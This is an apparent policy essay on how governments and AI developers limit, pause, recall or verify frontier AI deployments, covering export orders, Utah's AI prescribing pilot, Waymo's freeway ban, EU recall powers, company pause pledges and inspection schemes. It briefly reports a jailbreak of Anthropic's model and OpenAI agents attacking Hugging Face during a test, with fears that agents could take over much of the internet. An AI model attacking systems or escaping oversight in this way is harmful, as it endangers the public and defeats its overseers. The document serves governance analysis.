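The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic made it harder to read the order charitably. In February the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes speculation that the administration was singling the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this because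 it suggests a wider concern about cyber capabilities. But the government negotiated with OpenAI before its launch, whereas it issued the order to Anthropic after the company had already launched.

Companies now have more reason to comply, whatever they think of the government. A person familiar with the events told Axios the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" in which no company would dare to defy the White House. Altman told his staff that they needed to work with officials' input on safety even when they disagreed with it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to consider what investors would pay for a company whose main product the government might switch off. The government can therefore be more confident that developers will hold back when it asks, but developers have more reason to doubt that a review described as voluntary will stay voluntary.

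The episode could also make companies warier of each other. Amazon's report led to the removal of Anthropic's best product within about a day. Amazon had invested in Anthropic, so sabotage is an unlikely motive, but a direct competitor could make a similar report to harm a rival. Developers that fear this may let fewer outsiders test their models, which would keep dangerous flaws hidden for longer. The shared severity scale should help by making a minor finding less likely to cause a shutdown.

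The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries, and allies suddenly lost tools they had been using for cyber defence. Foreign governments now know that Washington can withdraw an American model overnight without explaining why, which gives them a motive to build or buy models that it can't switch off.

### Permits for acne cream and driverless cars

Utah began a pilot on 5 October 2026 in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

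In the first stage, a doctor can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may receive the wrong cream, but someone will look at the case. Once doctors check only samples, a mistake may never be noticed.

A small trial also proves little about rare mistakes. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3 per cent of patients, a trial of 100 patients would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. By the same standard, 500 patients without a serious mistake would rule out only error rates above about 0.6 per cent. That may be good enough for choosing acne creams, since doctors can usually correct a bad choice, but it would be far too weak for a system that could help someone attack a power grid.

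California partly reversed a public deployment on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. It did so after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, going further than California required. A week later its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

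In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California could act without disputing that figure, because cars with a low average injury rate can still behave dangerously in one particular setting, and the state could restrict that setting alone. The Fable order was not targeted this way, partly because capabilities in a general-purpose model are harder to separate than roads. Anthropic's new classifier was an attempt to separate them, but it also blocked some harmless work.

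The ban is also unlikely to end Waymo's freeway service permanently. Waymo paused these rides once before in 2026 and later resumed them. Resuming them may take longer this time because, as Carscoops reported in November, Waymo had no fix yet for one of two safety recalls (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

### The European power to recall a model

The European Union's AI Act includes a power to reverse deployments. Under Article 93, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to end use by existing customers. The Commission can also take the milder step of asking the provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about harm on a European scale.

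A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a possible danger. The Commission can then evaluate the model and require the company to give it access, including to source code. Before asking for any measure, it may open a formal dialogue with the company. If the company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the company ignores a measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's highest court.

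Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). That delay does not apply to the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

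The procedure addresses much of what Anthropic complained about in June, though the dialogue is optional and the Commission could skip it in an emergency. A recall covers only the European market, so a developer could keep selling the model elsewhere. The Act also largely doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own internal processes. The powers are only four months old, so the Commission has had little chance to show how it would use them against a popular American model.

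### What the permits have that states lack

| Case | Legal basis | Reason for the limit | What stayed available | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law, in an untested use | A reported jailbreak | Anthropic's older models | Negotiation, without published conditions |
| GPT-5.6 | None; a government request | Officials' view of its cyber abilities | Access for about twenty partners | More tests, without published criteria |
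| Utah's prescribing pilot | State approval | Little experience with a new use | A short list of treatments | Supervision loosens after 100 and 500 patients |
| Waymo's freeway ban | State regulation of driverless cars | Cars drove into a closed road | City streets | The state can readmit the cars |
| EU recall power | AI Act | A breach or a serious risk | Depends on the measure | Binding commitments can close the case |

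The two permit schemes work partly because Utah and California have undisputed authority over what a company may do on their territory, and the company knows this before it starts. The Commerce Department had to stretch a law to cover Anthropic, but it could threaten an American company with penalties. It has no such power over a Chinese developer's service in China, and Beijing has none over OpenAI.

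Failures are also easier to see when an AI system is used outside a laboratory than inside one. Police officers watched a Waymo car try to get past them, and Utah's doctors read the first prescriptions one by one. The flaw in Fable 5 came to light because Amazon could use the model. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a comparable view of the other country's models in internal use.

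States could more easily agree in advance on what would trigger a limit, since that requires no common authority. Anyone can understand Utah's thresholds of 100 and 500 patients. But the American threshold for covered models is secret, so China cannot know when an American developer is supposed to hold a model back, and it has no reason to match the limit. If Washington wanted its review to reassure Beijing, it would have to reveal at least part of the threshold, and that might show which cyber capabilities it considers most useful.

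Reversibility is the one feature that states already have, since each can lift its own limits whenever it likes. California's power to readmit Waymo reassures the company without threatening anyone, because California doesn't run a rival taxi service. But when a state limits its own AI deployment to reassure a rival state, the rival's main reason to doubt that the limit will last is that it can be lifted so easily.

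## Do developers keep limits that their rivals have not accepted?

A company can lift its own limits as easily as a state can, and it has the most reason to do so when its rivals have accepted none. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down for weeks or months without a promise from anyone else, but each chose when its slowdown began and ended. Anthropic had once made a promise that would have removed that choice, but withdrew it before facing the situation it feared, in which it would stop while careless rivals carried on.

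### From a promise to a recommendation

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and, as GovAI's analysis recounts, promised to pause if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how the company loosened its rules over the next two years:

- In October 2024 it kept the promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was still far from the danger thresholds.
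- In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger one level ahead.
- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard had to stop.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it had found that fixed tests could miss new dangers. But the changes also made the promise easier to keep.

Anthropic dropped the promise itself on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include maintaining its current protections against biological weapons and publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The recommendations are more demanding. For example, once AI can automate AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that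 even attackers backed by a leading state could not do catastrophic harm by stealing its weights. Anthropic will promote this standard but "cannot commit" to meeting it alone.

### Does it help to stop alone?

Anthropic argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. If a careful company pauses and careless ones continue, the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and the world may end up less safe.

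Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each create a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^4, or 7.8 per cent. Stopping makes the world less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other four above about 2.5 per cent. For the argument to hold, the careful developer's research and example would have to be keeping every rival's risk about a fifth lower than it would otherwise be.

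Amodei believes that Anthropic has this kind of influence. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, which could cancel the benefit, and nobody has measured either effect.

Even if Anthropic is right about the risk, its argument is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on its promises. A rival learns little from a promise to hold back when doing so has few drawbacks. The rival needs to know what the company will do when a competitor is about to overtake it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that all the leading companies want to build AI the right way, but that it is unclear whether the public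 can trust them to do so with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

In Anthropic's defence, a promise that a company would break under pressure is worse than none, because others may rely on it. The 2026 policy is probably a more accurate guide to what Anthropic would do, but it gives rivals less reason to hold back.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced the unconditional promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. First, it will delay while it has a clear lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similarly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match their level of safety and delay if necessary. Third, if one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

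None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the most likely situation in a race. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The two commitments to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic has changed what that means. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. By July, Anthropic was looking for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or for a doubling in the pace of AI progress that was plausibly due largely to automation. A dramatic speed-up from AI does not count if other factors keep the overall pace steady. AI could therefore do much of Anthropic's research without triggering either commitment.

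OpenAI's rulebook, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a competitor clause that works the other way round. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It may then relax its own requirements, subject to four conditions that it lists in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It must:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
- admit publicly that it is making an adjustment
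- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's

The difference matters most when a developer is unsure what a rival has done. In that case OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, while Anthropic's commitments to delay do not apply. OpenAI's clause is therefore more reassuring on paper, though OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the conditions. The clause may not last, since the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework.

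### How three willing firms can all end up waiting

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something only if named others do it too. Suppose firms A, B and C would all like a limit. A and B will each start once one other firm has started, and C will start once both A and B have. All three are sincere, but nobody starts. If A drops its condition and goes first, B follows and then C does. However, A is exposed until B starts, and can't be certain that B will.

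A simultaneous pledge removes that exposure. The limit begins on 1 March if all three firms have signed by then, and otherwise binds nobody. Suppose the payoffs match the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if all limit deployment, 1 each if all race, and, if only some limit it, 0 for a firm that limits and 4 for one that deploys. If either of the other firms refuses to sign, A gets 1 whether it signs or not. If both sign, A gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, so signing never leaves it worse off.

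The pledge works even in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm can't get the payoff of 4 by refusing to sign, because its refusal releases the others from the pledge. But it could sign and then secretly deploy after 1 March, so the pledge helps firms get started without preventing cheating.

The firms must also decide who has to join. If two signatures were enough, C could stay out and get 4 while A and B got 0, so A and B would refuse to sign too. If everyone must sign, any firm can block the agreement. The best rule requires signatures from exactly those firms that could ruin the limit by staying out.

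They also need a rule for leaving. If A can leave without warning, it gets a head start. If A must give sixty days' notice and the others are released on the same day as A, it gets no head start and its payoff falls from 3 to 1. Someone outside the three firms should decide whether the conditions have been met, since each firm might otherwise claim a breach whenever it wanted to leave.

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the leading laboratories would all have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. The newsletter Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, dismissed this as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. But such a condition can be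 sincere, since it also makes the pledge safe to sign. A better criticism is that Anthropic gave few specifics, so rivals had no definite offer to accept.

### The two pacing essays

In September, Amodei went further and dropped the condition from one part of his plan. He had changed his mind about the pace of AI because AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

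Dario Amodei's essay proposed three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. On the day the essay appeared, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. A first mover is supposed to lead others to follow, as happened here, although admitting evaluators is a smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

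On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators and bar companies from training or deploying more capable models unless they met matching safety standards.

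The most unusual proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to build a more capable successor. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a developer normally takes 120 days to build each successor, a 90-day wait stretches that to 210 days. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the developer could produce about twelve generations a year without the wait, but only about three with it. The wait therefore slows development most when AI speeds it up most. The effect would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

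OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours later. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each capability threshold, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved.

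OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a threshold.

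According to Diario TI (*OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*), the main difference between the plans is that OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories, while Anthropic relies on law. OpenAI does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

### What the companies have done so far

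| Limit | What companies have done alone | What they propose for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Anthropic: 14 days, as an experiment | Anthropic: 60 to 90 days, by law |
| Training | Anthropic: a delay of at least six weeks to its next large model; OpenAI: a pause in September | Anthropic: government power to block training; OpenAI: proof of safeguards before each threshold |
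| Measuring capability | OpenAI: a decision to publish its perplexity over time | OpenAI: shared thresholds |
| Outside scrutiny | Both: embedded evaluators | Anthropic: embedded evaluators, by law |

OpenAI began slowing down before Amodei's first essay. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, it announced in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that it had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

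Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next large model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions). No security incident had forced the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it.

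The pause may set Anthropic back less than that suggests. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The pause is also more than a delay, because Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and is moving more than a hundred other employees.

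Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't check the new one. Anthropic also released new models in September and November, and its shares rose on the day of the announcement. The newsletter accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic disclosed one in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A rival can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic slowed down this time, but has no assurance that Anthropic will do so again when a competitor is ahead.

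The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly shows how much further Anthropic would go if the law also bound its competitors. It has not said whether it would accept a full pause on the same terms. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. Without an answer, other developers can't tell whether Anthropic would still object to a pause that everyone joined.

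### Why competitors can't simply sign a pledge

Competition law makes a simultaneous pledge risky, because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product can resemble a cartel. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they based the complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

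Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Several current and former officials think companies can already cooperate on safety without an exemption.

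They may be right about safety research but too optimistic about pace. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. That statement does not necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a staged limit would have to set. Companies could describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view in advance. Until one does, the law discourages the simultaneous pledge and leaves companies to act separately, so even three willing firms end up waiting.

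Legislation avoids this difficulty because each company can obey the law without making an agreement with its rivals. It could also bind companies that would never sign an agreement. David Sacks, the White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. A law could exempt small developers, but safety advocates warn that smaller models that anyone can download and alter are dangerous too. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed nothing, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column.

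### Strong models that stay inside the company

Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some wanted to stop training new ones, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

A limit on public release does not stop a developer from gaining an advantage by using its model internally. Suppose two developers each withhold a new model from the public for 90 days. One leaves its model unused, while the other uses its model to speed up its research by half. The second developer does 135 days' worth of research in that time and ends up 45 days ahead, although both have kept the limit. Stricter release limits may make developers rely more on internal use for their advantage.

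Internal models can also affect people who have no access to them. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers who learned of it from Anthropic were worried enough to form an emergency review group.

OpenAI's competitor clause refers to a rival that *releases* a dangerous system, so it doesn't cover a model that a rival has developed but not released. Anthropic's commitments do cover such models, though Anthropic may not know that they exist. Both companies have some rules for their own internal use. OpenAI requires a safety review before employees may use a model for practical work, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

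Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts internal use directly but exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and the company decides what counts as such work. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly. A competitor may therefore learn of the danger only after the 14-day wait has ended and the model is already being used to develop its successor.

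## How would a breach be detected, and what could the other side do about it?

Rivals can see a product launch, but not a developer privately using a withheld model to design its successor. For a limit to cover internal use, someone outside the company must be able to check what its data centres are doing and find a breach early enough to respond. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China all require some self-reporting, but that this doesn't replace outside checks.

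### What has to be checked

Suppose a developer has agreed to keep a new model at the second step of the ladder, available to twenty vetted partners, and to withdraw an older model that proved dangerous. The table lists the claims a rival would want to check, roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Claim | How an outsider could check it | Would this work now? |
|---|---|---|
| The public cannot use the new model | Try to get access | Yes |
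| Declared data centres hold the declared chips | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Yes, if the host admits them |
| Use stays below an agreed scale | Compare declared work with power use and network traffic | Not yet reliably |
| Only the approved model runs there | Re-run samples of the work; collect signed records from the chips | In trials, but not against a determined state |
| Only approved customers use it, for approved purposes | Sample requests without exposing private data | No |
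| No large undeclared data centre exists | Track chips from the factory; use spies and whistleblowers | Partly |
| No copy of the withdrawn model runs anywhere | All of the above, plus control of every copy | No |

Counting chips depends more on diplomacy than on technology. Inspectors could start immediately if they had access, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). But a chip count doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

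Claims about use are much harder to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that deployment is generally harder to regulate than development. People use a model in many places and for many purposes, and their requests contain private or secret information. A small amount of use can do damage, so inspectors may have to examine a large share of all use. Most existing methods of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer take many times longer than producing the answer. Even a full record may not show whether a use was allowed, because a security tester and a criminal could ask for the same list of software flaws.

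The withdrawn model comes last because running a copy takes so little hardware. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, have 1.28 terabytes of memory. That is enough for the weights of a trillion-parameter model, so a cluster that fits in a back room could run one copy. It could help a team of researchers, though it couldn't serve a million users. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists proof of secure erasure among the supporting technologies that some checking schemes need. Such a proof can show that a particular machine was erased, but not that nobody copied the weights beforehand. Scher and Thiergart think it more promising to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely.

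### Six ways to catch a violator

In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, each developer or government confidentially declares which large data centres it has and what it uses them for. Inspectors then check that the declarations are true, that the declared work is allowed, and that nothing is missing. There are six largely independent layers of checks, three based on equipment and three on people.

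Security features in AI chips would give the clearest evidence of a breach. Secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, and confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's secrets. With both, a chip could sign a record of which model produced which output. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

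These features probably would not withstand a hostile state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that was certified to a high security level. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because both sides can inspect them and add them to existing data centres. Network taps, the second layer, would copy a random sample of the traffic between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. The third layer uses sensors to measure quantities such as electric power. If a data centre draws enough power for 9,000 busy chips but has declared work for only 6,000, its owner has to explain the difference. Inspectors could also re-run random pieces of the declared work on chips they trust and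 check whether the results match.

Sampling is good at catching large breaches. If a developer secretly sends one per cent of its requests to a forbidden model, checking 300 random requests gives a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. But if a hundred forbidden requests, hidden among a billion, were enough to plan a cyberattack, even a million random checks would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore much better for enforcing limits on scale than for enforcing bans on particular uses.

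The three remaining layers are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. They need little new technology and rely on the difficulty of keeping a secret among many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a one per cent chance of revealing a breach, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one did. With 30 people, the chance falls to 26 per cent. A government could weaken these layers by choosing loyal staff and watching them. They will also weaken as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will need to know.

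Chip tracking would be the main defence against hidden data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to their destruction more easily than they could search a country for secret buildings. Tracking would be weaker against chips already sold and training spread over many small sites. Satellites may miss a data centre underground or underwater, but the contractors who build it might reveal it.

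Together, the six layers are more likely to expose a breach than any one alone. If each had a 30 per cent chance of doing so, and their failures were unrelated, the combined chance would be 88 per cent. But a violator will choose the route where detection is least likely. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of breaches in declared data centres but only 20 per cent of those in hidden ones, the violator will build a hidden one and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

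### What exists and what needs years of work

Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes could start soon. According to Scher and Thiergart, most other methods need years of research. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules about computing in data centres today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They expect separate devices to be ready sooner than new chips, perhaps after several months of concentrated work. A new chip design would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing power.

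These forecasts depend on work that had barely begun when Baker and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2025. Most of the technical problems on their list were getting little or no attention. They knew of $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices.

In the most recent assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers writing for the Safe AI Forum, present three complementary approaches to verification. These are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and their mechanisms vary in maturity. The researchers want the two countries to develop methods that both can trust. If only American engineers designed the sensors, Beijing would have good reason to suspect that the sensors were being used for spying.

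Checks are also only as useful as the rules they test. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, warns that measuring what the most advanced models can do is still difficult. Inspectors might prove that a model had passed its safety test even though the test had missed the danger.

### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that states often choose an arms race over a cheaper mutual limit because monitoring reveals more than compliance. An inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may also reveal where the other is weak. A state willing to keep the limit may therefore reject inspections, and its rival will not accept the limit without them.

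The main example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing the inspectors who could have confirmed this. It had some reason to fear inspections, because American intelligence used them to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings.

The trade-off is worse for AI in one way, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model, while an inspector who sees a nuclear warhead can't take it away. Inspectors might also learn where military data centres are or what the armed forces ask their AI to do. A company's rival could learn its training method, and a government inspector might later work for a competitor.

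Suppose, as in the earlier games, that a limit is worth 3 to each party and a race is worth 1. If inspections expose secrets worth 2.5 to a party, the limit is worth only 0.5 to it, so it prefers to race. Inspection methods that give the same assurance but expose secrets worth less than 2 would make a deal possible again.

Harack and colleagues propose doing the most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, that both sides build and guard. One side would bring its encrypted model, the other would bring its secret tests, and only the result would leave the facility. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit, so even thousands of answers would reveal very little of a model whose weights take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the machines if the other tried to seize them. Construction could start now, but nobody has published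 robust solutions to some of the security problems the facility would face.

States could also agree to inspect records only after a delay, when the secrets in them matter less. This would better protect the inspected side, but the other side would learn of a breach later.

### Is Chinese compliance impossible to verify?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, doubts that any of this would work with China. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that he contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry and said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

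Sacks is largely right about the present. Harack and colleagues also found that states can't yet verify compliance with detailed rules for data centres. But they expect this to change with a few years of work, even if they assume the worst about some conditions, such as developers being able to train large models across many small sites and armies using AI for secret purposes. The exception is AI-enabled weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited.

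The Cold War comparison also helps his opponents, because the superpowers had to develop their means of verification. New ways of checking missiles gave negotiators more options in the 1980s and helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

Timing is a better argument for Sacks. If Amodei is right that a dangerous group of agents could appear within six to twelve months, methods that need five years will arrive too late. Governments would have to choose cruder limits they can check sooner. Baker and colleagues point out that a cap on the number of chips a country owns requires no knowledge of what those chips do. But such a cap would also restrict harmless uses, and inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips.

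Some Chinese experts want verification too. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing a model's weights. But a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote in September that substantive talks could begin only after Washington showed that its safety rules worked on American companies. Sacks is unwilling to rely on China's word either, so each side is waiting for proof from the other.

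Better technology may not end this stand-off. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports no clear consensus on how much a tested, ready-made system would change political decisions. A government that wants to win the race may find another reason to refuse.

### How fast and how certain must detection be?

Imperfect detection can still deter cheating. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a party got 4 by deploying alone, 3 under mutual limits and 1 in a race. If rivals discover a breach with probability d and respond immediately, a violator who is caught gets 1. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d, which is no more than the payoff from keeping the limit once d reaches one third.

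If rivals respond only halfway through the stage, a violator who is caught gets 2.5, and the probability of detection, d, must be at least two thirds to deter cheating. If they respond three quarters of the way through, the violator gets 3.25 and gains from cheating even if detection is certain. Adding a penalty of 2 in that case would lower the required d to about 36 per cent. Losing the benefits of later stages also helps deter a violator, unless the breach puts that party permanently ahead.

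Fast detection matters most for a company's internal use of its model, because even a perfect record of that use is little help if inspectors read it after the model has finished designing its successor.

### From a question to a penalty

Evidence will often be ambiguous. A data centre's unexplained power use might come from a faulty meter, a badly written program or a secret training run. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps:

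- ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent joint commission
- investigate the suspicious site or team more closely
- demand more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows
- in an emergency, ask the other side to switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation
- impose part of a penalty, so that nobody can profit from a series of doubtful cases

The other side also has to know whom to blame. A Chinese company might break a limit without Beijing's knowledge, or an American cloud provider might not know what its customer is running. Baker and colleagues would require providers and governments to report the breaches they find. A provider or government that didn't report a breach it should have noticed would then come under suspicion.

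Once the breach is clear, the mildest response is for the others to suspend their own limits to a similar extent. This is the most practical response between developers because it requires no court or treaty body. But it puts more untested systems into use, and a developer that is behind may have no comparable model to release.

Penalties punish a breach while leaving the other limits in place. A government can fine a company or withdraw its licence, whereas a company wronged by a government can do little beyond going to court or publicising the breach. States can impose sanctions, stop selling chips or cut off shared access to AI systems. Coercion, from cyberattacks to air strikes, is the last resort.

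A snapback restores earlier measures automatically, or almost automatically, after a breach. It is meant to stop the violator's allies from blocking a response. The best-known test is the nuclear agreement with Iran.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, coordinated by the European Union. Iran would limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It promised that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, which is suitable for power stations. Weapons typically need about 90 per cent. It would hold no more than 300 kilograms of this low-enriched uranium and cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100.

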